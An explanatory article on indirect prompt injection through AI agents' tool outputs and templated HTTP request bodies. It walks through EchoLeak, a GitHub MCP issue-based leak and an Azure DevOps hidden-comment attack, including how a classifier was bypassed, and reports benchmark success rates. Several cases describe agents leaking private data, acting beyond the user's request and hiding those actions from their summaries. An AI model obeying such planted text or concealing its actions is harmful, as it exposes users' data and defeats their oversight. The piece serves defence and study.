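# Prompt injection through tool outputs, and the risks of HTTP tools with templated request bodies

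## How an agent calls an HTTP tool

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. An attacker puts text where the model will read it, and the model follows that text as though the software's owner had written it. Riley Goodside posted examples of the attack, the first of which made a model prompted to translate text print a taunt. Willison (2022) named the attack the next day in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. Three days later, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot built on a language model, and users got it to reveal its own instructions.

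An agent is a language model run in a loop in which it can call tools and read their results. Many of these tools are HTTP tools, which send a request to a web service and return the response to the model. That response may contain text written by a stranger. When the model makes its next call, software may build the new request by pasting the model's values into a template. Reading the response and building the request can both go wrong, for different reasons.

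OWASP, a nonprofit that ranks software risks, put prompt injection first in its August 2026 list for language-model applications, for the third year in a row, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. It would have fallen outside the top ten if the ranking had used only recorded incidents. OWASP says few clear-cut cases reach a public database because teams work hard to defend against injection.

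### The loop

A language model produces text, so it cannot contact a service itself. *How tool use works*, in Anthropic's developer documentation for the Claude models, explains that the model emits a structured request and ordinary code carries it out. With an HTTP tool, the steps are as follows.

1. The application sends the model the user's task and a description of each tool, including the arguments it takes. An argument is a value the model supplies when it calls the tool.
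2. The model returns either an answer or a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and a set of arguments.
3. Software turns the call into a web request. It puts the arguments into the request template, the operator's fixed pattern with placeholders, and adds the operator's credentials. (The operator is whoever set the agent up.)
4. The service acts on the request and sends back a response.
5. The application adds the response to the conversation and sends everything to the model again. The model answers, or calls another tool, and the loop goes round.

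The model receives a tool's description and result, but not the code behind it. A well-built tool can therefore use a password or access token that never appears in the model's context, which is the text the model is given to produce its next output.

In the fifth step described in OpenAI's *Function calling*, the application sends the tool definitions, the original prompt, the model's call and the tool's output together. The output is typically a string in a format the developer chooses, and the model interprets it. Declaring a format for the response doesn't necessarily change this. Docker's *API Tool*, a manual page for an HTTP tool, says the operator can attach a schema describing the response, but the model still receives a raw string.

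An operator who runs the loop can inspect a tool's response before passing it to the model, but this isn't possible with some tools. For example, Anthropic runs its web search and web fetch tools on its own servers, where the model may search, read the results and search again before the operator's application receives anything.

### What goes into a request

HTTP is the protocol programs use to make requests to web servers. A request has a method, usually GET to read something or POST to submit it. The host is the server's name, and the path identifies a resource on that server. A question mark after the path introduces an optional query, a set of named values often used to filter or sort results. Headers are named values that give information about the request, such as the format of its contents or the caller's credentials. The body contains the data the client submits.

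That data is often JSON, a text format for structured data. Curly braces enclose a list of fields, each with a name in quotation marks, a colon and a value. Text values also need quotation marks, unlike numbers.

Operators can usually put placeholders in several parts of the request. Agora's *Custom Tools*, the manual for one commercial agent platform, allows them in the path, query, headers and body but forbids them in the host name, so a model on that platform cannot use its arguments to choose the server.

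The software that fills the template may run inside the agent's application or elsewhere on the network. When it runs elsewhere, the setup now often involves the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard by which agents discover and call tools. Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024, according to *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026). By July 2026, its main development kits had close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the project's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026). An MCP call to a remote server is itself an HTTP POST request whose JSON body contains the tool's name and arguments.

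Most web services predate MCP and don't understand such a message. A gateway is software that sits between agents and services and turns tool calls into ordinary web requests. AWS's *OpenAPI schema targets* describes Amazon's gateway this way and adds that it also formats responses. Higress' *MCP Server Plugin Configuration* documents an open-source gateway that converts calls without new code. The operator writes a request template for each tool, names a stored credential for the service behind it, and may add a response template, which selects and rewrites parts of the response before the model reads it. Without one, Higress passes on the service's raw response.

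One tool call can produce two HTTP requests, one from the agent to the gateway and one from the gateway to the service. The first carries the arguments as separate, labelled JSON values. The gateway may build the second from a text template, in which case the boundaries between values depend on how it fills in the template.

### A shop's support agent

Suppose a shop's support staff work with an agent that has two HTTP tools. One, `read_order`, takes an order number and returns the order's record, including a note the customer wrote at checkout. The other, `open_ticket`, files a ticket by POST. Its body template, the part of the request template that produces the body, looks like this:

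```
{"order_id": "{{order_id}}", "priority": {{priority}}, "note": "{{note}}"}
```

Double braces mark the placeholders. The quotation marks around `order_id` and `note` are part of the template because JSON requires them for text. `priority` doesn't need them because it is a number.

Some product manuals recommend or show templates like this. Nacos is a service registry that works with the Higress gateway, and its *MCP Template Configuration Manual* has an order-creation example with quotes around the product number and the note but not the count. The *http* page in Google's MCP Toolbox documentation shows a template with quotes around the name but not the age.

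In a harmless run, an employee tells the agent that the customer with order 4417 received a lamp with a cracked shade, and asks it to open a ticket. The model calls `read_order` with the order number. The tool's software inserts the number into the URL path, attaches the shop's access token in a header and sends a GET request. The order service returns a JSON record that lists one desk lamp, delivered on Tuesday, and includes a note in which the customer asks the courier to leave the parcel next door. The application adds that record to the conversation.

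The model then calls `open_ticket` with three arguments: the order number, a priority of 2, and a sentence about the lamp. The software fills the template and sends this:

```
POST /tickets HTTP/1.1
Host: support.shop.example
Authorization: Bearer SHOP_TOKEN
Content-Type: application/json

{"order_id": "4417", "priority": 2, "note": "Lamp shade cracked on arrival. Customer asks for a replacement."}
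```

`SHOP_TOKEN` stands for the real token. The ticket service reads the JSON, stores the ticket and returns its number. The application passes that response to the model, and the employee learns from the model's reply that the ticket is open.

The finished request combines text from several sources. The operator wrote the method, host, path, header names and all the JSON punctuation. The model supplied three values, and the token came from a secret store. Klaviyo's *Create Agent Tool*, which documents customer-service tools on a marketing platform, requires the operator to declare whether each template variable's value comes from the call, from Klaviyo itself or from a stored secret.

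The customer contributed nothing to this ticket. But the customer's note was in the model's context when the model wrote the arguments, and if the task had said to "include any delivery instructions", the model would have put the customer's words in the `note` field.

### Direct and indirect injection

In direct prompt injection, the user types the malicious instruction, while in indirect prompt injection, a third party places it in content that an agent later reads. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term and concept of indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker prompted the model directly. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that when an application retrieves outside content, people with no access to the application can give it instructions by planting text where it is likely to find it. They argued that retrieval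 blurs the line between data and instructions, so much that processing untrusted text resembles running a stranger's code. The consequences they listed include control over whether and how an application calls other services.

An employee at the shop who tries to persuade the agent to ignore its rules is attempting direct injection, while a customer who writes instructions to the agent in an order note is attempting indirect injection. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre lists support tickets, web pages, documents and emails as possible carriers of indirect injection.

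The difference matters because the two attackers have different permissions. An employee who attacks directly has an account, and the shop can limit what that account may do. In the indirect case, the employee is an honest victim with legitimate access who asks for something routine, and a customer with no access to the ticket system can influence what the agent does there.

### Two ways to misread a note

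A customer's note is data, but both the model and the ticket service can misread it. The model reads the note in the response from `read_order` and may take part of it as an instruction. If the model copies the note into an argument, the software pastes it into the body template, and the ticket service parses the resulting text to find where each field begins and ends. If the software doesn't escape quotation marks, one in the note can end the field early, so that the service reads what follows as JSON structure.

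Either failure can happen without the other. A customer who uses a double quotation mark for inches when giving a lampshade's measurements can break the ticket's JSON without meaning any harm or influencing the model. A model that has followed a planted instruction can still produce a request with valid JSON.

The broken ticket is an example of a class of bugs that programmers have known about for decades, the best known of which is SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. A program is vulnerable if it builds a query by joining its own text to whatever a visitor typed, because the right punctuation can turn part of the input into a command. The remedy is a parameterized query, in which the program passes the query with markers where the values go and supplies the values separately. The database then treats the values only as values, whatever they contain. As Willison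 explains, the database software handles the quoting and escaping.

Body templates can be fixed in the same way. The software can pass the values to a library that writes the JSON with the correct quoting and escaping, a process called serialization, instead of pasting text between quotation marks. The Nacos manual tells operators to escape quotes in a hand-written body and, for complex structures, to let the gateway build the JSON from the arguments.

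In 2022, Willison hoped for something similar for models, an interface with one slot for instructions and others for data, which the model would treat differently. A reader soon told him that one GPT-3 model already had separate slots for instruction and input, and that text in the input slot could still override the instruction. By April 2023, Willison had added that such "parameterized prompts" looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on the current architecture of language models.

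*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why. A database has separate mechanisms for executing commands and handling values, and a parameterized query keeps a value from being executed as a command. A language model has a single mechanism, which predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens so far. Those tokens include the operator's rules, the employee's task and the customer's note.

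Applications do label tool results, and Anthropic's interface has a dedicated block for them. Developers can also train models to give tool results less authority, and David C agrees that marking outside content makes injection harder. But the label is just another input to the model's prediction. A model can be trained to follow it most of the time, whereas a database given a parameterized query cannot run the value as a command. David C therefore thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection as thoroughly as parameterized queries eliminate SQL injection. OWASP's August 2026 advice rests on a similar judgement. It recommends designing the surrounding system on the assumption that the model's boundary will eventually fail, and restricting what the model may do and where its output may go.

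David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. The shop's agent fits the description closely. The customer has no token for the ticket service, but the tool's software attaches its own token to every `open_ticket` call the model makes, whether the employee or the note prompted the call. The ticket service accepts the token each time because it is valid.

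## How text in a tool's response steers an agent

A customer's note can lead to a call to `open_ticket` only if the model treats the note as an instruction. The note's location inside an order record and the employee's different request both indicate that the model shouldn't follow it. The model may do so anyway, because it receives both the note and the employee's request as text.

### One sequence of tokens

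The model predicts each token from a single sequence that contains the operator's rules, the tool descriptions, the employee's request, and all earlier tool calls and results. Special tokens mark where each part starts and its role. Typical roles are system (the operator's rules), user (the employee's request), assistant (the model's own output) and tool (the results).

Software can keep the labels accurate by encoding the customer's note as ordinary text, so that the note cannot contain a real role marker. But no software enforces what a label means, and a tool result has to influence the model's next step to be useful. The model learned how to respond to the labels in training, from many conversations in which the right response was to follow instructions in user text and treat tool text as information. Other features of the text, such as how well an instruction seems to fit the task, can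 outweigh this learned tendency.

Developers can't simply train a model to ignore every instruction in a tool result, because ordinary work sometimes requires the agent to follow them. For example, an employee may ask the agent to follow the returns procedure on the shop's internal wiki. The model has to judge which instructions the user's request covers, and an attacker can choose wording that makes it misjudge.

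### One altered result

A little notation shows how far one note can reach. Let $q$ stand for everything the model has at the start: the operator's rules, the tool descriptions and the user's request. Let $c_k$ be the agent's $k$-th tool call and $r_k$ its result. The next call is then

$$c_{k+1} = f(q, c_1, r_1, c_2, r_2, \ldots, c_k, r_k)$$

where $f$ is the model. The final answer comes from the same function. Software usually picks tokens partly at random, so strictly speaking $f$ gives a probability for each possible next call, and the same note may succeed in one run and fail in another.

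In the lamp example, $c_1$ is the call to `read_order`, $r_1$ is the order record with the customer's note, and $c_2$ is the call to `open_ticket`. Suppose the customer had written a different note, so that the record was $r_1'$ instead of $r_1$. The agent has already made $c_1$, so that call stays the same, but $c_2$ is now $f(q, c_1, r_1')$ and may differ. If it does, the ticket service receives a different request, so $r_2$ may differ too, and a third call would depend on all of these changes. In a run of $n$ calls, an altered $r_j$ can change all $n - j$ calls that follow.

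The altered result also stays in the agent's context at each later step. If an agent reads a malicious note and then makes five harmless calls, the note is still there when it makes the sixth. Some applications shorten long conversations by replacing old results with a summary, but the model writes it from those results, so the summary may still contain the malicious instruction.

The danger of a tool's response therefore depends on what the agent's other tools can do. `read_order` looks safe by itself because it only reads data, but its result helps determine what the agent sends through `open_ticket`.

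### Where outsiders' text enters a response

Free-text fields, such as the order note, names, delivery addresses and file titles, are the most obvious entry point. Microsoft (2026) lists issue bodies, pull request descriptions and comments as untrusted content that agents process on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. An issue is a post that reports a problem or makes a request, and a pull request is a proposed change to the code. A web page may hide some of the text in such a field from human readers, even though the service returns that text to the agent's tool.

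Reviews and support tickets can reach more agents than an order note. A note affects the agent that handles one order, while a product review may enter the context of every agent that looks up the product. The reviewer needs no relationship with any of those agents' users.

Error messages are easier to overlook. A service that rejects a value often quotes it in the error, and a service that reports a fault may include lines from a log of what visitors sent. The operator may assume that all the text in an error comes from the service, or may check successful responses and forget that failed calls also return text to the model.

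When a tool fetches a web page, the response may include the page's title, its description for search engines, captions for images and comments in its code, most of which visitors don't see. Reddy and Gujral (2025) recount in *EchoLeak* that Greshake and colleagues used hidden text on a web page to make a chatbot override its rules.

In all of these cases, an honest operator's tool passes on an attacker's text. If the operator is hostile, the whole response is suspect, including fields that no customer can edit. The operator also sees each call's arguments and can tailor the response to them. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, warns that an agent cannot distinguish a malicious MCP server from a legitimate one, and that a malicious server can hide instructions in its tool descriptions. These descriptions are part of $q$, so they can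 influence even the first call.

A tool can also become malicious after an operator has approved it. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Flags MCP Tool Descriptions as Hidden AI Agent Attack Path* notes that a tool's name and visible summary may stay the same while someone changes the metadata that guides the agent. It recommends that companies keep a list of approved servers and publishers and review changes to them.

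### What an injected instruction can change

An injected instruction can change what the agent tells its user, which values it passes to a tool, which tools it calls, or what it stores for later.

Injected text can make the agent give a false answer without triggering another tool call. For example, a customer's note might lead the agent to tell the employee that the shop has already approved a refund. The log of the agent's requests would look normal, and the damage would depend on whether the employee acted on the answer.

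When injected text changes an argument, the agent makes the call the employee expected but with a different value. In `open_ticket`, this could be a higher priority or another customer's order number. Both are valid values for their fields, so the ticket service has no reason to reject the request. Someone would have to compare the call with what the employee asked for to notice the problem.

An extra tool call is easier to spot in a log, because the tool may have nothing to do with the task. It can also do more harm, because many coding agents can run programs. Muncaster (2026) reported in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* that Tenet Security researchers had found attacks that could trick such agents into executing arbitrary code.

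Some agents keep a memory, which is text that the application saves in one session and supplies to the model in another, so an instruction stored there can take effect later. In the notation, part of a result $r_j$ from Monday's session becomes part of $q$ on Friday. Chu describes how a document retrieved in a routine web search can corrupt an agent's memory and influence an unrelated session weeks later, with no detectable anomaly at either point. Chu's survey covers an attack called MINJA, in which attackers who could only send an agent ordinary queries planted entries in its memory with a 98.2% success rate.

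Malicious text can pass from one agent to another even if neither agent has a memory. If the shop's agent copies a customer's malicious note into a ticket, another agent that reads the ticket the next day receives the customer's text from the shop's own ticket system.

Researchers have measured delayed effects much less than immediate ones. Chu classified 116 papers on agent security by the component under attack and by how long the attack took to work, and found no benchmark that tested attacks persisting across sessions. Chu did the classification alone, so some papers might belong in other categories, but such errors would affect the exact counts more than the finding that no paper had such a benchmark.

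### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails, files and Teams chats. Researchers at Aim Labs found that an outsider could make Copilot leak an organization's data by sending an employee one email (Ravia, 2025, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*).

When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot's search could retrieve the email from their mailbox along with internal documents, which put the outsider's text and the organization's data in the same context. The email contained the researchers' instructions to pick out the most sensitive information and add it to a web address on a server they controlled. Copilot followed the instructions and included an image at that address in its answer. The employee's browser automatically tried to load the image, which sent the information to the server. Ravia calls the flaw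 "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything.

Microsoft had several safeguards in place. A classifier was meant to catch injected prompts before they reached the model. The researchers got past it by addressing the email to a human recipient and never mentioning AI. Another safeguard, which removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers, missed some link formats. A browser policy let the page load images only from approved domains, but one approved Microsoft service would fetch an outside address on request, so it passed the data on. The email also led Copilot to omit the email from its listed sources, so the employee would have had little reason to suspect it.

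Anything in Copilot's context could have leaked, including chat history and retrieved documents. According to Ravia, no administrator setting would have prevented this. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, keeps a database whose entry for the flaw, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists its severity as 9.3 out of 10. The entry classifies the flaw as command injection, an older category for input that a program wrongly executes.

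Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. In Reddy and Gujral's timeline, Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May and published an advisory on 11 June, and customers didn't have to do anything. They write that Copilot now strips certain links and embedded images from incoming outside content, and that Microsoft reportedly added options to keep outside communications out of some of Copilot's work. The first change closes the route that Aim Labs used. The second goes further, because a model can't follow instructions in an email that never enters its context, but Copilot also loses any useful information in that email.

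Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind. It targeted a real product, but researchers carried out the attack, and Microsoft found no evidence that anyone else had used the flaw.

One altered result changed Copilot's answer, and the browser made the outgoing request, so Copilot did not need a tool for sending data. An operator who watches only an agent's tool calls would miss this kind of leak. Ravia proposes the term "LLM scope violation" for the underlying problem, in which untrusted input directs a model to use trusted data in its context without the user's consent. He argues that an email from outside an organization should have no control over data from inside it.

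### The GitHub MCP server

The second case involved an agent with tools that could both read and write. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (26 May 2025) describes an attack on agents that use GitHub's official MCP server. The attacker starts by filing an issue in a public repository (a project's collection of files). Outsiders can file such issues, and the owner's agent may later read them.

In the demonstration, a user with one public and one private repository asked an agent, Claude Desktop, to look at and address the open issues in the public one. Docker's *MCP Horror Stories* (2025) reports that the agent listed the issues and read one disguised as a friendly suggestion to give the project's author more recognition by adding information about the author and their other work. The agent then listed the user's repositories, read the private one and put what it found into a pull request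 on the public repository, where anyone could read it. The leaked information included the name of a private project, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

The user's request contributed to this outcome, because asking an agent to "address" issues means asking it to act on what other people wrote. A pull request is a normal way to do that, but the user would not have wanted the steps between the first call and the last.

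According to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, the proof of concept did not use a bug in the server. The server acted for the user's account, so it could read the private repository. One access token covered both repositories, so every call was authorized. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, which could have stopped the attack, but Docker says most users choose to allow calls permanently.

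Docker's article introduces its series as accounts of hackers who broke into actual companies, but this instalment describes a demonstration by Invariant Labs and names no company that lost data this way.

Since the server worked as intended, the remedies restrict what an agent can do after it has read a malicious issue. An operator can issue a token that covers only the repository the task needs. Docker offers a rule for its gateway that records the first repository an agent accesses and blocks calls to any other for the rest of the session. In Docker's test, a call to a public repository went through and a later call to a private one failed. The rule works whether or not the model has followed an injected instruction, because ordinary code enforces it. However, it also blocks legitimate work that spans two repositories, and it doesn't prevent harmful changes within the first one.

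In August 2025, GitHub took a narrower measure, announcing that its hosted MCP server would scan tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as access tokens (GitHub, 2025). It did so because public content can trick an agent into pasting credentials into a call. This kind of scan isn't designed to catch the salaries and travel plans that leaked in Invariant Labs' demonstration, because they aren't credentials.

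### Azure DevOps in 2026

A year later, a similar attack worked on another Microsoft product. Microsoft provides an official MCP server for Azure DevOps, a service where teams store code, review changes and run automated releases. *Invisible Ink* (2026), a post by the security company Secure.com, describes a finding that Manifold Security published on 21 July.

Francisco Rosales, a researcher at Manifold, hid instructions in an HTML comment in a pull request's description. The website does not display such comments, but the server returned the text word for word to the agent. When a reviewer asked the agent to review the change, it started a release in a different project, read a confidential wiki page and posted the page's contents in a comment the attacker could see. Rosales had also told the agent to approve the change and to leave all this out of its summary. The attack worked on both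 Copilot CLI and Claude Code.

The agent used the reviewer's credentials throughout, so it took only actions that the reviewer could have taken. As Underhill (2026) reports in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*, the danger is that an attacker can use a developer's permissions through a hidden prompt. Reviewers tend to be senior and have access to many projects, whereas the attacker needs access only to the one where the pull request appears.

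Microsoft's server already had a partial defence called "spotlighting", which wraps untrusted text in markers so that the model can tell it apart from instructions. It applied this to wiki pages and the output of automated releases, but not to pull request descriptions. When Secure.com published its post on 22 July, Microsoft had acknowledged the report but had not yet released a fix. Secure.com advised teams to limit the agent's token to the project under review and to remove tools that a review does not need, such as those for running releases and reading wikis.

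Microsoft researchers found a comparable gap in Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action, which runs an agent inside a project's automated build process, where secrets such as passwords are often available. The action could hide those secrets from commands that the agent ran, but not from the agent's tool for reading files. In both products, the developers had protected some tools against a danger they had identified, but the agent could still use another tool that lacked this protection.

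### Ranking instructions by source

Spotlighting works better if the model has learned what the markers mean. Developers therefore train models to rank instructions by source, an approach often called an instruction hierarchy. The operator's system text usually comes first, then the user's messages, then tool results. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one from the higher-ranked source.

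To teach this, a developer can build training conversations in which a tool result contains an instruction that conflicts with the user's request, and reward the response the model would have given without that instruction. For the shop's agent, one example might be an order note containing a demand for the highest priority, with a priority-2 ticket as the correct output. Other examples contain lower-ranked instructions the model should follow, such as the steps in a wiki page the user asked it to apply, because without them the model might learn to ignore useful text.

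In the earlier notation, suppose $r_1'$ is the result $r_1$ with an injected instruction added. Training tries to bring about

$$f(q, c_1, r_1') = f(q, c_1, r_1)$$

for as many such instructions as possible. If this held for every instruction an attacker could write, injected instructions would have no effect. Training makes it more likely to hold for instructions that resemble the examples, and attackers are free to look for ones that don't. Ravia says that good datasets of real-world injections are scarce, because an injection can take on any topic, tone or language. He was writing about the classifier in front of Copilot, but a developer who trains the model itself has to anticipate the same variety. How much the training lowers the attack success rate depends on the model and on how hard the attacker tries.

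Better training data would still leave cases where text in a tool result doesn't appear to conflict with the user's request. In the GitHub demonstration, the user asked the agent to address the issues, and one issue contained a request to add to the project's documentation. A model that ranks the user above the tool result could still treat that request as part of the user's task. False statements can cause the same problem. If a customer writes that the shop has already approved a refund, the message contains no instruction, but the agent may repeat the claim or act on it.

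Source labels are also coarse. The response from `read_order` has a single tool label, but the shop's software wrote the delivery date and a customer wrote the note. The model has to trust the delivery date to do its job, but if it trusts the whole response, it also trusts the customer's note. Reddy and Gujral suggest tagging content by its origin, so that text from outside an organization carries its own marker. This gives the model better information if the software can identify who wrote each field.

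Text can also lose its original label when the model copies it. If the agent summarizes the customer's note, the summary carries the assistant label. If the agent then saves the summary to its memory, the application may supply it in the next session alongside the operator's rules, with no sign that the content came from a customer.

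## How often injected tool output succeeds

Researchers measure how well a model resists injected text by the attack success rate, the share of injection attempts that get the agent to do what the attacker wanted. The rate depends on what counts as an attempt and as a success. An attempt might be an untested draft or an attack that has already worked elsewhere. Success might mean that the agent made the wrong tool call, or that it also kept the call out of its reply to the user. Published rates range from 0% to above 95%, and differences between models explain only part of that range.

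### Repeated attempts

A low rate per attempt is less reassuring if the attacker can keep trying. Suppose each attempt succeeds with the same probability $p$, and the outcome of one has no bearing on the others. All $n$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$P_n = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

Here is what the formula gives for two rates, 0.5% and 8.5%:

| Attempts | 0.5% per attempt | 8.5% per attempt |
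|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| 15 | 7.2% | 73.6% |
| 50 | 22.2% | 98.8% |
| 200 | 63.3% | almost 100% |

At the lower rate, a customer who left malicious notes on 200 orders would more likely than not get one past the shop's agent.

Real attempts are rarely independent, though. Suppose a model always obeys an injection in one situation out of 200 and never does in the other 199. Its average rate is also 0.5%, but an attacker stuck in one situation gains nothing from a second try. When situations differ like this, the formula overstates the risk from repeated attempts. It can also understate the risk, because attackers learn from their failures and may do better on later attempts.

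Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 model, show how much the assumption of independent attempts can overstate an attacker's chance of success. They come from the model's system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's safety tests. VentureBeat reports that in a test where the agent worked through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. If attempts had been independent, the attacker's chance would have reached 79% after eight attempts and near certainty after 200. The measured figure after 200 attempts was 78.6%, probably because some test cases were much harder than others and still resisted attack after the easier ones had failed.

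### Fixed test sets

Two benchmarks from 2024 established how researchers measure injection through tools. InjecAgent, by Qiusi Zhan and colleagues, has 1,054 test cases in which a tool's response contains an attacker's instruction. AgentDojo, by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, runs an agent in a simulated environment and pairs user tasks with attacker goals. *Will the User Ever Know?* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026) uses a version of AgentDojo with 949 pairs: 144 in banking, 105 in the chat service Slack, 140 in travel and 560 in office work. An average over all the pairs therefore mostly reflects the office tasks.

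In the same study, the success rate depended heavily on the attack. On the same tasks and the same model, Qwen3-235B, an instruction simply inserted into the tool's output succeeded in 3.1% of the pairs, the strongest attack that came with AgentDojo succeeded in 37.6%, and one that Lee and colleagues designed succeeded in 55.4%. Testing only the simplest attack would have made the model look fairly safe.

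A fixed list of attacks also becomes less informative over time. Developers train new models to resist known attacks, so scores approach the maximum even if a new attack would still work. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company dropped two older injection tests, one of them for search and function calling, because recent models had saturated them. Fixed lists can overstate the strength of defences too, because an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence it faces, can get past one that scored a 0% attack success rate on a fixed list.

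Among newer benchmarks, ART and b3 use crowdsourced attacks, WASP and OS-Harm test agents that operate a computer through its screen, and AgentDyn uses more open-ended tasks than the early benchmarks. Researchers still use AgentDojo because they can add new attacks to its simulated environment.

### A public competition

The largest of the 2026 studies let people invent attacks and revise them. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition run by the security company Gray Swan, with a $40,000 prize pool. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, not counting duplicates.

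The organizers wrote 41 scenarios: 18 involved tools for areas such as shopping, healthcare and finance, 15 involved coding, and 8 involved operating a computer through its screen. They used four only in a trial round, which the reported results exclude. Each scenario gave the agent a legitimate task and the attacker one place to put text, such as the body of an email that a tool would return. It also specified a harmful action that the attacker had to make the agent take. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker has to make it mark a message about a contract deadline as read.

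In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and concealed it in its final reply. Ordinary code checked for the action, and a language model judged the concealment. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These rates count every attempt, including those that participants chose not to submit for judging after seeing the agent's response. Participants submitted 67,634 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded, so the overall success rate was 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions. The requirement to conceal the harmful action also lowers the rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action, concealed or not, in about 16% of attempts, almost twice its headline rate.

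Successes accumulated at a roughly constant pace for each model, so participants had not run out of working attacks when the competition ended. The successes were unevenly spread across scenarios. Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts over 37 scenarios, or about 324 per scenario. If participants had divided their attempts evenly and each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, about 80% of the scenarios would have seen at least one success, but only 35% (13 of 37) did. Participants succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios.

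Dziemian and colleagues then replayed 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. An attacker can therefore develop an attack against a strong model and expect it to work on weaker ones. One family of nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

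Attacks that had succeeded against a model often failed when replayed against the same model. A single test is therefore weak evidence of how reliably an attack works on a model, whether the attack succeeds or fails.

General ability did not predict resistance to attacks well. Across the models, the correlation between attack success rate and score on a test of graduate-level science questions was weak and not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% on Kimi K2. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its general ability. Within the Claude family, however, the more capable models resisted attacks better.

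The ranking may partly reflect different settings, because most models ran with their step-by-step reasoning turned off, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 ran with it on. Staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the study, and those companies and Amazon helped design the scenarios. This could have favoured their models, although Amazon's and Meta's did worse than the Claude and GPT models. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking, because the organizers hid the names and changed the aliases from person to person.

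Unlike a stranger writing an order note, participants also saw the conversation up to the point of attack and knew the exact tool call they had to cause. But they had only one place to put text and couldn't adapt to the agent's behaviour over several turns. Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper limit for one-turn attacks of this kind, not as an estimate of how often attacks happen.

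### Plausible instructions in network operations

*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study of agents that help run computer networks, reports far higher rates. It uses 130 scenarios in which a model reads a ticket, alert, log or chat message and chooses one of six simulated tools. Most of the tools look something up, but one changes the network's configuration. In 80 of the scenarios, the text contains an injected instruction. Testing those 80 on three small open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, gave 240 attack runs.

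Without any defence, the agents chose an unsafe action in 82.5% of these runs. Half of the attacks openly told the agent to ignore policy, and these succeeded 67.5% of the time. The other half gave a plausible reason, such as a false claim that a manager had approved the change, and succeeded 97.5% of the time. Llama3.1-8B chose an unsafe action in 58.8% of its runs and Qwen2.5-7B in 96.3%.

The 82.5% rate and the competition's 8.5% aren't directly comparable, because the network study tested three much smaller models and counted an unsafe action whether or not the agent hid it. In the undefended runs, the agents also hadn't been told that an approval mentioned in a ticket doesn't count, and a new employee without that rule might also believe the ticket. When Shayoni and colleagues added instructions that explained this rule, the rate fell to 25.6%, though plausible attacks still succeeded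 almost three times as often as blunt ones.

The comparison between blunt and plausible attacks is the most useful result for other kinds of agent, because the models and tools stayed the same. An attack works better if its instruction looks like part of the job, as it did in the malicious issue in the GitHub demonstration. None of these studies separates the effect of the attacker's goal from the effect of the reason given for it. The competition's organizers deliberately chose harmful actions that were close to the agent's task, and left varying that closeness to later work.

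### Whether the user would notice

The attack success rate is the same whether or not the agent tells the user about the injected action. An employee who reads "I have opened the ticket and raised your customer's refund limit" can object, but if the agent raises the limit and mentions only the ticket, the employee has no reason to look further.

Lee and colleagues therefore divide it into two parts. The covert success rate is the share of all runs in which the injection succeeds and the agent's final reply gives no sign of it. The overt success rate is the share in which the injection succeeds and the reply reveals it. Every success is one or the other, so

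$$\text{attack success rate} = \text{covert success rate} + \text{overt success rate}$$

The tests covered Qwen3-235B, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and another language model judged whether each reply disclosed the injected action. The strongest attack included with AgentDojo succeeded in 41.8% of runs on Gemini 2.5 Flash. In 34.7% of runs, it succeeded and the reply didn't disclose the injected action. The user would therefore have seen nothing unusual in the reply after 83% of the successful attacks, compared with half on GPT-4o-mini.

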